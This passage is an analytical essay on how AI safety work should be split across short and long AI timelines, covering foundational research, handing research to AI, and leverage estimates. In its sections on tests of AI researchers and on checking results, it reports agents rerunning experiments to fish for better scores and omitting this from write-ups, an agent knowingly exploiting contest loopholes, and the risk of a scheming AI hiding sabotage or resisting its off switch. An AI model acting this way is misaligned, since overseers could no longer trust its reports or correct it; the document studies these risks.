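In a reply to Ord's essay, Dickens agreed that forecasts should be wide but doubted that people in AI safety are hedging well against AI arriving early. He thinks too many of them are working on solving alignment, which is less likely to succeed if AI comes soon, and too few on gaining time. He had also seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment on a short timeline.

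Ord and Dickens could both be right, because Ord asks which date people have in mind and Dickens asks whether their plans would work by then. A team might expect transformative AI in 2028 while developing an alignment method that won't be ready until 2033. Its stated aim is to help if timelines are short, but it can succeed only if they are long. If many projects are like this, the field may be unintentionally relying on transformative AI arriving late. A funder could check for this by comparing each project's realistic finishing date with the last date on which its results would be useful.

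Dickens proposes a pause, but he firmly prefers it only if timelines are short. If timelines may be longer, he thinks some research could be more valuable.

### Why one person should not hold the whole portfolio

A field with hundreds of people can prepare for several timelines at once, but one person who divided the week between testing models and a doctorate would probably do both badly. Ord therefore wants somebody to prepare for each plausible timeline, without asking any individual to prepare for all of them.

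One person also can't change the field's overall balance much, so they should work wherever one more person adds most. Suppose, in the earlier model, that early arrival has an 80% chance and double weight, and that 95 of the 100 people are already preparing for it. The next person would do more than twice as much good by preparing for late arrival, even though it is much less likely. Differences in ability can reverse this, so someone three times as good at testing models as at building institutions should test models.

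A group also risks losing proportionally less to wasted work than an individual does. If AI arrives while an author is waiting for the publisher, the author loses years of work, but the field loses only a small part of its total effort.

Ord applied this reasoning to particular people when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He agreed with much of Ryan Greenblatt's case for focusing on short timelines, and thought Greenblatt was right to do so. But he thought someone with even odds of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 might well be right to continue. He thought the same might be true of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who is looking for a fundamentally different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. Bengio's project could help bring about the delay it needs, because governments might be more willing to delay superintelligence if they could see a safer way to get its benefits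 later.

The mix of short- and long-timeline work could still disappear if everyone reads the same forecasts and follows the same advice. Ord complained in July about people who say that all work should have demonstrable effects within 12 months. Wiblin had not heard anyone go that far, but Jurkovic's advice to non-technical people came close four months later. Such advice can be right for most people who hear it and still do harm if it leaves nobody preparing for longer timelines. Funders and career advisers are best placed to notice this because they see many people's plans at once. As a first step, Ord suggests listing the projects people would wish somebody had started if they learned they had 10 or 15 years.

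## The case for continuing foundational research, and whether AI could finish it

Ord's list of long-term projects includes foundational research, which is work on basic questions about minds, agents or neural networks that people expect to take years to become useful. It is the easiest work to cut when time looks short. If the median timeline is two years, the hypothetical seven-year theory project keeps only 9% of its value. Defenders of foundational research argue that hiring more people later cannot make up for lost years, and that AI might finish what people have begun.

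### What three programmes would deliver

Agent foundations is the study of what it means for a system to have goals, make choices and reason about itself. The standard mathematics of decision-making describes an agent that is separate from the world it acts on and has unlimited time to think. But a real AI is part of that world. People can copy it, retrain it or switch it off, and it can build other AIs. Researchers in this field want to define an agent that would let people correct it even as it became more capable. Engineers would then know what to aim for, though they would still have to work out how to train such an agent.

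Learning theory tries to prove how well a system will do after learning from experience. Many of its proofs assume that the true world is among the hypotheses the learner starts with, which is unrealistic for an AI in a world far more complicated than itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, drops this assumption. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a set *K* of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy π whose worst expected result is best:

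max over π of (min over μ in *K* of E[*U*, given μ and π])

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time. It would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, because that is the least the ticket could be worth on average. The long-term goal of this research is to prove that an AI built in a certain way would do what its user wants, even in a world it can't fully model.

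In his work on natural abstractions, John Wentworth hypothesizes that very different minds, learning about the same world, will settle on many of the same concepts, such as "tree" or "person". If he is right, a finished theory could help researchers find a concept inside an AI and check that it matches the human one. For example, a developer who wants an AI to respect people's consent needs to know which of the AI's internal concepts, if any, represents consent.

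All three programmes are a long way from producing a method a company could use. Hobbhahn put fundamental research in the second layer of his plan for a similar reason.

### Why hiring more people may not help

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent many years on agent foundations, thinks some of this work has to be done in sequence. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives a toy model in which aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

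Forty people could complete this work in 25 years if four worked on the long pieces and the other 36 did five short pieces each, but even 4,000 people would need 25 years.

Soares was answering researchers who accept speeding up AI a little if their work helps alignment more. If AI is 26 years away and they bring it two years closer, AI arrives before anyone has finished the long pieces of alignment work. That is fatal in the model, even if they complete all the short ones.

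He expects the work of developing the right concepts to be much harder to divide among many people than the work of observing how today's models behave. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for years and rethink the basics. Sometimes a new generation must grow up with a flawed set of concepts before anyone sees how to replace it. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, no matter how many people join.

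Soares has also noticed that skilled newcomers with their own vision tend to start new research directions, so quadrupling their number doesn't finish any existing programme in a quarter of the time. More directions improve the odds that one of them is very good, but each still takes some minimum number of years.

A commenter objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up greatly, as it does in wartime. Another participant replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once somebody does.

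A different reply was that a complete theory may not be necessary. People could develop methods good enough for the AI they have, use that AI to find methods for the next one, and repeat this to stay ahead. The commenter who suggested this expected AI to take at least a few years to get from ordinary human ability to genius. The faster AI improves, the less time people have for each step, so METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled counts against this approach.

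The serial-time argument also does not fully justify funding theorists. If the long pieces take 25 years and superintelligence arrives in three, people will not finish them even with funding. Taken alone, the argument favours a slowdown. Soares hopes that alignment researchers will make major progress over "years and decades", although decades is longer than his median timeline. He expects more time in the futures that go well, so he plans for those. Someone who thinks a good outcome is possible within three years has less reason to plan for longer timelines.

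### Handing unfinished work to AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) argues for continuing foundational research even if AI arrives soon. Once AI can do alignment research, it could take up a programme that people have begun and explained well, even one that would have taken them decades to finish. Without such a programme, people must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue.

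Nesov therefore thinks researchers should make as much partial progress as they can in the years or months before AI takes over the work. He mainly means agent foundations and decision theory, since AI control and interpretability are more likely to be useful soon anyway. Hobbhahn's suggestion that people write 100 project proposals for AI researchers has a similar purpose.

Preparing research for AI to finish requires different choices from finishing it by hand. Two suggestions favour doing the hardest thinking now and leaving the laborious parts for later. In a reply to Nesov, Jurkovic recommended postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. A commenter called Mis-Understandings thought the most useful things to have ready were a way of verifying an approach and evidence on whether it could ever work. Jurkovic also thought researchers should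 build up credentials and good relations with AI companies, which may briefly want many human experts to supervise AI agents.

### When earlier work makes the difference

Suppose a programme needs 20 researcher-years of work, and each year's work depends on the year before. AI can do 10 researcher-years of it between the handover and the deadline. Human work before the handover changes the outcome only if it brings the remaining work below 10 researcher-years. In the table, people have three years before the handover and complete one researcher-year of the work in each.

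| Years of the series left now | Left at handover if people stop now | Left at handover if they continue | Does AI finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 17 | No, in either case |
| 15 | 15 | 12 | No, in either case |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | Only if people continue |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | Yes, in either case |

The three years of human work matter only if the programme has between 10 and 13 years left. This is much narrower than claiming that all foundational research keeps its value.

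The AI's ten years of work must also be done serially. An AI that follows a line of thought five times as fast as a person would finish in two years, and one 15 times as fast would finish in eight months. A million copies working at human speed for two years would complete only two years of the serial work, however much they did in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that such limits could slow AI progress in general or keep it from exploding. But AI might get round these limits, for instance because its judgement about which experiments to try could improve much faster than a person's.

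Nobody knows how much AI will contribute. Suppose a research programme has 20 years of work left, and AI is equally likely to do any amount from 0 to 40 years' worth. Three years of human work would then raise the chance of finishing from 50% to 57.5%, a large effect for one small team. But estimates of AI's speed could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose instead that AI could contribute anywhere from a tenth of a year to 1,000 years, with each tenfold range equally likely. The same human work would then add less than two percentage points, because AI would usually do either far less than is needed or far more.

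People can also make the AI's work more productive, which is closer to what Nesov has in mind. If they spend the three years stating the problem so clearly that the AI gets more than twice as much done, it can finish all 20 years' worth of research. If they instead spend that time proving the next theorems, 17 years' worth remains, which is more than the AI can finish.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

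Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

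On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Its method slowed training, and accounting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 found nothing that helped.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments, so they could get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only briefly in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

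Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but neither fully matched its result, so knowing the idea was not enough. The experiment covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and separate credits for running experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper by the standards of a leading conference. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

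The agents could handle the engineering. They fixed faults in rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, although nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The agents also began with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, they saw almost all the same failures.

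The handover example assumes that an AI with more time makes more progress. An agent that stops exploring after five hours with most of its money unspent does not fit this assumption, and making it faster would not help.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for taking a side in the debate about superintelligence. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and released most of the material so that others could judge it.

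### Agents on alignment questions

One of the two questions was close to alignment research. Staff at AISI had helped write the original paper, on the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. Other researchers had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent did not answer the question, but it did find that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, which interested the reviewers.

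Agents have done better on an alignment problem where attempts could be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wen and others in which several agents worked in parallel on using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Researchers study this as a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The agents beat the human result, though the human effort was limited. A program could grade every attempt by testing the stronger model, so the agents never had to decide what counted as a good answer.

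### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of the company's own research AI leads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people.

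To produce the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude investigated how staff did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. Anthropic's AI was therefore assessing its own importance, and outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate without the company's records, but Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check such figures.

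A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking even if the ratings are generous. But the total doesn't show which tasks AI leads, and slow tasks can hold up the rest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else went at its old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with tasks that people lead, so its actual effect could be larger. Foundational research tries to bring about major paradigm shifts, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's view in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between them.

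The models in the Epoch and Kirgis experiments are no longer the best. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress was fast and becoming harder to measure. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. They scored each model by how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect result it closed. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. A perfect result may be impossible for anybody, so these percentages do not show what share of a researcher's job AI can do.

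Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but their successful methods all resembled ones already in the literature. Models can also fall short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

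### Problems with checkable answers

A mathematician working with AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the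 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports further computer checks, which also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines.

The proof makes it hard to argue that AI cannot carry out a long chain of difficult reasoning. It is also evidence that AI can compress serial work in at least one field, because 167 years of human effort had not been enough to find it. But Claude could build on the concepts from those 167 years, which fits Nesov's argument that earlier human work makes AI more useful.

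Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but the checker made that unnecessary because mathematicians had long agreed on what the hypothesis states and what would count as a proof. The checker gives the same result whoever runs it, so an AI can make an enormous number of attempts and discard the failures without asking a person. Developers can also use the results to train better models. For an open-ended question, somebody must first decide what would count as an answer, and experts may disagree.

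A researcher might define a correctable AI as one that never interferes with its off switch, and another AI might then prove that a certain design fits this definition. Even if a computer confirmed every line of the proof, a machine of that design might build a second AI with no switch, or talk people out of using its own. A proof checker can't catch this mistake in the definition, because it has no information about what the researcher was trying to achieve.

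Foundational research programmes include some problems whose solutions a computer can check and others whose solutions it can't. In infra-Bayesianism, for example, a computer can check a proof that an agent's losses stay below a certain bound, but this doesn't show whether planning for the worst case is a good way for an AI to deal with ignorance.

The mix of work changes what people should do before a handover. Suppose the 20-year programme is five years of work on definitions and 15 on proofs, and AI can do all the proofs but only three years of the work on definitions. People must do the other two years of that work. A team with three years before the handover could manage that, but the programme would fail if the team spent those years on proofs.

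Researchers usually alternate between definitions and proofs, because trying to prove something often reveals what is wrong with a definition. AI can already speed this up. If each half of the cycle used to take a year and AI cuts the proofs to a month, researchers can get through nearly three rounds in three years instead of one and a half. This weakens Soares's claim that several rounds of rethinking cannot fit into a few years, at least for programmes that rely heavily on proofs. It helps much less in fields where progress depends on somebody seeing the problem in a new way.

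### Could AI start the work as well?

An AI that can do the last ten years of a research programme might also be able to do the first ten. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues came up with sensible hypotheses without help. According to The Decoder, people at Anthropic were making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction by June. If AI contributes hundreds of years' worth of research, a three-year human head start will hardly matter.

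The head start from human research is most useful when AI is capable but has little time. AI could then finish a programme that needs 20 years of work if it started partway through, but not if it started from scratch. Human work can also keep an AI from choosing an easier problem than the one that matters. The agents in the experiment abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. An agenda that explained why those aims were worth pursuing might have helped, but it might not have been enough, since the agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore.

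Some research takes time that more intelligence can't shorten. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of research on ageing, which depends on following people for many years. AI could analyse the data quickly, but only if somebody had already started collecting it. Most theory about agents doesn't need such data, so this is a weaker argument for continuing that work now.

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines probably make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful. The commenter argued that theory takes time away from monitoring or policy, and that if today's agent foundations are flawed, giving them to AI could entrench bad ideas. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists like Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do.

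Theory may be worth funding even with a discount that large. If AI can use a theory that arrives late, so that it keeps a tenth of its value, the theory project from the earlier example is worth 3.6 points with a two-year median, up from 1.8, compared with 3.8 for the test. If everything takes two-thirds longer than planned, the theory project is worth 2.3 points and the test 3.0. These scores assume that the research direction is sound, which Charbel-Raphaël doubts.

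### Who would check the results?

A company that hands over alignment research has to rely on an AI that nobody has yet shown to be aligned. A commenter called Haiku listed this first among several objections to Nesov's argument, and thought AI governance was much more tractable than technical alignment. Kabir Kumar objected that the argument assumes AI will be capable enough to help a great deal but have few aims of its own. A scheming AI could easily hide sabotage in a subtle error in a theory of alignment, so the handover depends on Hobbhahn's condition about scheming as much as his own plan does.

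Honest-looking AI results already need careful checking. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, a real gain of 7.6%, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to do substantial regrading to find the true figure. A disputed definition of correctability would be harder to check because it has no measure comparable to training time.

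AI reviewers might help. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewing system never accepted either of the two papers the agents wrote, and it noticed many of the faults that human experts found. But it listed those faults among many trivial complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether the system can recognise good research or rejects everything. Unlike Epoch's study, this one found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

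People who work on foundations now would be the natural people to check AI's theories later, so there is reason to keep some of them in the field even if AI writes every proof. If checking conceptual work takes a tenth as long as doing it, people would need a year to check AI research that would have taken them ten years to do. If the AI produced that research in eight months, a plan that allowed only eight months would miss its deadline because the checking would be unfinished.

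### Would companies spend AI labour on it?

Jurkovic doubted Nesov's argument mainly because the leaders of AI companies decide what their AI works on. If they do not respect a research programme, their agents are unlikely to pursue it, and the earlier human work will probably have been wasted. Researchers therefore need to convince people inside the companies that their programme is worth pursuing. The agents might see its merits and persuade their managers, but Jurkovic did not count on this.

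Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because no company has a lasting lead and outsiders can use a nearly up-to-date model for whatever they like as long as one company sells access to it. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies control most of the computing power and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could speed up their own research. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power. He is probably right about pure theory, which needs few large experiments, but less likely to be right about work that involves training many models.

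Thane Ruthenis pointed out that outsiders could still fall behind. Companies might stop selling their best models because criminals could misuse them or because using them in-house became more profitable. A delay of 90 days also matters more when AI improves faster. At twice the old pace, 90 days bring as much progress as six months used to, and at ten times the pace, as much as about two and a half years used to. The doubling that METR measured relied heavily on models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders are already working with weaker tools.

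Safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. IT之家 reports the company's caveat that safety research often needs less computing power than training the best models, so 6% may understate the effort. Foundational theory could receive only part of that effort, but even a small fraction of a large company's AI labour could exceed everything the field's few theorists can do by hand.

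Outside funders could pay for AI labour too, as Hobbhahn has urged them to do for safety work in general. Wentworth advised researchers to learn the skills they will need to use AI productively. They can start by giving a public model their programme's next unsolved problem and everything a newcomer would need to know. If the model answers a different question or claims success too early, they have found a part of the programme they need to explain better before anyone hands it over.

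## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives soon

Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive around 2035 can still have good reason to prepare for 2027. If few other people are ready for an early arrival, one more person's work may do far more good in that case. A timeline deserves attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by a person's leverage in it, meaning how much good their work would do. Because leverage varies from person to person, two people with the same forecast can rightly choose different work.

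Suppose an experienced safety researcher and a first-year student agree on when AI research will be automated. The researcher could start a useful project tomorrow, while the student needs years of training.

| Arrival | Probability | Researcher's leverage | Researcher's total | Student's leverage | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2035 | 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
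| 2045 | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

The researcher should prepare mainly for 2027, and the student for 2035 or 2045. Anyone who has already discounted a project for the chance that it finishes too late would count lateness twice by including it in the leverage figure.

### Delaney's list

In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Oscar Delaney points out that people have argued far more about which timelines are likely than about which ones they can have more impact in. He lists reasons why effort might count for more if AI arrives soon and reasons why it might count for less.

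Neglectedness is the strongest reason to act on short timelines. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on its safety, so each of them contributes more. The size of this effect depends on how fast the field grows. According to Forethought, the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, the total amount of work done on AI safety would be 2.1 to 6 times as large by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, an extra year of work does 2.1 to 6 times as much good if AI arrives at the end of 2027 as it does if AI arrives at the end of 2035.

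This advantage disappears if the effect of someone's work grows as fast as the field. Suppose a recruiter brings in people who bring in others, so that the effect of the recruiter's work also grows by 10–25% a year. By 2035, one year of recruiting would amount to 2.1 to 6 years of work, which exactly offsets the field's growth. Neglectedness therefore favours short timelines for most researchers, whose work doesn't multiply like this, but not for successful field-builders.

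Delaney also argues that people can plan better for the near future because they know more about it. This argument is strong for work that depends on a particular company, official or model design, but weaker for general work such as teaching.

Citing option value, Delaney argues that people who prepare for an early arrival can switch to slower plans if AI takes longer, whereas those who start with slow plans may have no time to switch. This is a good argument for anyone who can postpone slow work without losing much. He makes an exception for plans such as community building, which need many consecutive years of work. At the same growth rates, a movement that starts two years late is 17–36% smaller on any later date than if it had started on time.

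On the other hand, many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. That is a strong reason for them to build skills now, but a much weaker reason to start on the problems of 2035, because most of what they achieve once they are senior will come from work they do at that stage.

Some work, such as certain international agreements and movement building, can succeed only over a long period. Delaney thinks people best suited to such work have to rely on longer timelines. This is true, but it shows only when the work could succeed. Other work might still do more good even if timelines are long.

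Political tractability is the weakest of these reasons now. If the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules, longer timelines offer a chance of a more receptive government. But the next president takes office in January 2029, so this is as much a reason to prepare for AI arriving in 2029 or 2030 as in 2045. Control of Congress could change even sooner, in January 2027.

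Delaney thinks the reasons for short timelines are a bit stronger overall and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, that date is about half as far away as the median. Someone with a two-year median would plan for AI in about one year, and someone with a 12-year median would plan for it in about six. Delaney calls this very simplistic and agrees with Ord that people should have wide forecasts. He says that in principle they should weigh their impact across every timeline.

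### Whether danger raises leverage

Two more items on Delaney's list depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. An optimist will think much of the danger comes from AI arriving early. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% if it does and 10% if it arrives later. Early and late arrival then each contribute eight percentage points to the total risk, so half the danger comes from a scenario with a one-in-five chance of happening. A pessimist, who expects disaster if AI arrives early, will think most of the hope lies in it arriving late.

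A logistic success curve, which Delaney mentions, can represent both views. It is an S-shaped curve that relates effort to the chance of success. If the chance of success is *p*, a small amount of extra work raises it by an amount proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)

Extra work changes the chance of success most when the odds are even, and little when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The table applies the formula to three invented views, where success means avoiding catastrophe.

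| View | Chance of success if AI arrives early | Chance of success if AI arrives late | Where a little extra work helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 90% | Early, by a factor of 2.7 |
| In between | 30% | 70% | Equal |
| Pessimist | 2% | 20% | Late, by a factor of 8 |

Anyone who argues that short timelines offer more leverage because they are more dangerous therefore also has to think that an early arrival is survivable. Even then, the curve covers only ordinary work that makes success slightly more likely, not projects that change the arrival date, such as a pause.

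### Greenblatt's reply to Ord

In a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, Greenblatt agreed with many of its points and with its apparent thesis that forecasts should span a wide range of dates. But he thought that most people, or at least most of the field's labour weighted by worker quality, should still focus on short timelines.

He argues, in part, that short timelines have more leverage because they get too little attention now and because it is easier to design work for a world that has changed little. He also considers them riskier and thinks most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier situations, though he notes that this depends on his views on risk. He would be nearer the optimist than the pessimist on the curve above. Finally, he expects people to think better about near and concrete situations, mostly for psychological reasons.

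Greenblatt also put a high probability on short timelines, about 25% for full automation of AI research and development within 2.5 years and 50% within five. He acknowledged that the arguments for these figures are not clear-cut and that experts disagree about them. He usually states something close to his own view, so that forecasters don't defer to one another in a circle. Taking other people's views into account makes his forecast a bit wider and its median longer, but it also raises his probability of very short timelines, so he thinks the adjustment makes little difference to what people should do.

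His forecasts have moved a lot. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and called his guesses unstable.

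Greenblatt and Ord's disagreement about dates could lead them to different priorities even if they agreed about leverage. If early arrival has probability *p*, it deserves more attention than late arrival when its leverage is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as high. That threshold is 1 at Greenblatt's 50% probability of arrival within five years, and 4 at Ord's 20%. If both thought effort counted three times as much if AI arrives within five years, Greenblatt would put most of his effort there and Ord would not. Definitions explain some of the gap between their probabilities, because Ord's forecast was for transformative AI.

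### Does the work transfer?

Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually transfers well if timelines turn out to be long, and rarely does much harm in that case. He thinks that work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones in practice.

If he is right, a lower probability of early arrival is enough to justify preparing for it. Suppose a short-timeline project keeps half of its value if AI arrives late, while a long-timeline project keeps a tenth of its value if AI arrives early. If both are worth the same in the case they are meant for, the short-timeline project is better if early arrival is more than 36% likely. If both kept the same share, the threshold would be 50%.

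Forethought partly agrees. Its note gives the example of researchers who come together to work on short timelines and could move on to other problems if they had more time. But it adds that postponing long-timeline work sometimes has drawbacks.

Skills and working relationships probably transfer better than techniques do. For example, Hobbhahn's January 2025 plan relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, a safeguard that had already weakened by the autumn of 2026. Some short-timeline work could do harm later. A campaign that warns of disaster in 2027 may lose credibility in 2028, and someone who helps a careful company stay ahead because AI seems imminent may speed up the whole race. Slow projects can also transfer better than Greenblatt's comparison suggests if they produce something useful early, as doctoral work often does.

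Recruiting adaptable people is useful on nearly any timeline, because they can change plans when forecasts change. Greenblatt has argued elsewhere that funders invest too little in retreats and other ways of building a community concerned with the long-term future, because "flexible, impact-obsessed people are very useful". Delaney lists growing the AI safety community as work for medium and long timelines, but a retreat that changes what an experienced engineer does next month can also help when timelines are short.

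Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that perhaps a large share of effort should go into improving how the future goes if people avoid an AI takeover, and that perhaps this effort has more leverage on long timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim but is very uncertain about both.

### Forethought's two kinds of impact

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill examined both claims in Forethought's January 2026 note. They separate two ways of doing good:

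- **Takeover impact** comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- **Trajectory impact** comes from making that future better, for instance by preventing a coup that uses AI. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

In Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter version of the note, a footnote gives the total gain. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

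(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid one, from 0 for a future as bad as takeover to 1 for the best achievable. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for taking the best available action. If *P* is 70% and *K* is 0.2, raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.002 to the expected value of the future, while raising *K* by 0.01 adds 0.007. A small improvement to the future can therefore be worth more than a small reduction in takeover risk, although it may be much harder to achieve.

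Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely be in front. Progress would then be rapid and driven mostly by software, with no binding international agreement in place. The safety community would have plenty of money but little time to spend it well.
- By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but with a substantial chance that China did. New companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders. Society would have had years to get used to AI, and progress after automation would probably be slower than in 2027.
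- By the end of 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower still, so people might get a great deal of help from human-level AI before superintelligence arrived.

### How much is the future worth on each date?

To estimate *K*, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the probability of avoiding four kinds of failure. The first is extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The second is other catastrophes, mainly wars and pandemics. Even if people avoid those, a third failure could occur if too few powerful people have values that would become good ones after careful thought. The fourth is that people settle on their values too early, fall for persuasive but false ideas, or fail to strike bargains with those who have different values.

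Each percentage assumes that there has been no AI takeover and none of the failures in the rows above.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
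| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Product, recalculated** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |

According to the note, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. The ratios are 1.31 and 1.56 when calculated from unrounded products.

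The note has a larger error for 2045, where it gives Taylor's product as 0.14, but her four factors multiply to 0.157. Taylor's future is therefore worth 1.75 times as much in 2035 as in 2045, not 1.93. MacAskill's printed 0.043 should be 0.042, which raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. The ranking stays the same, with 2035 best and 2045 worst, but on MacAskill's figures 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

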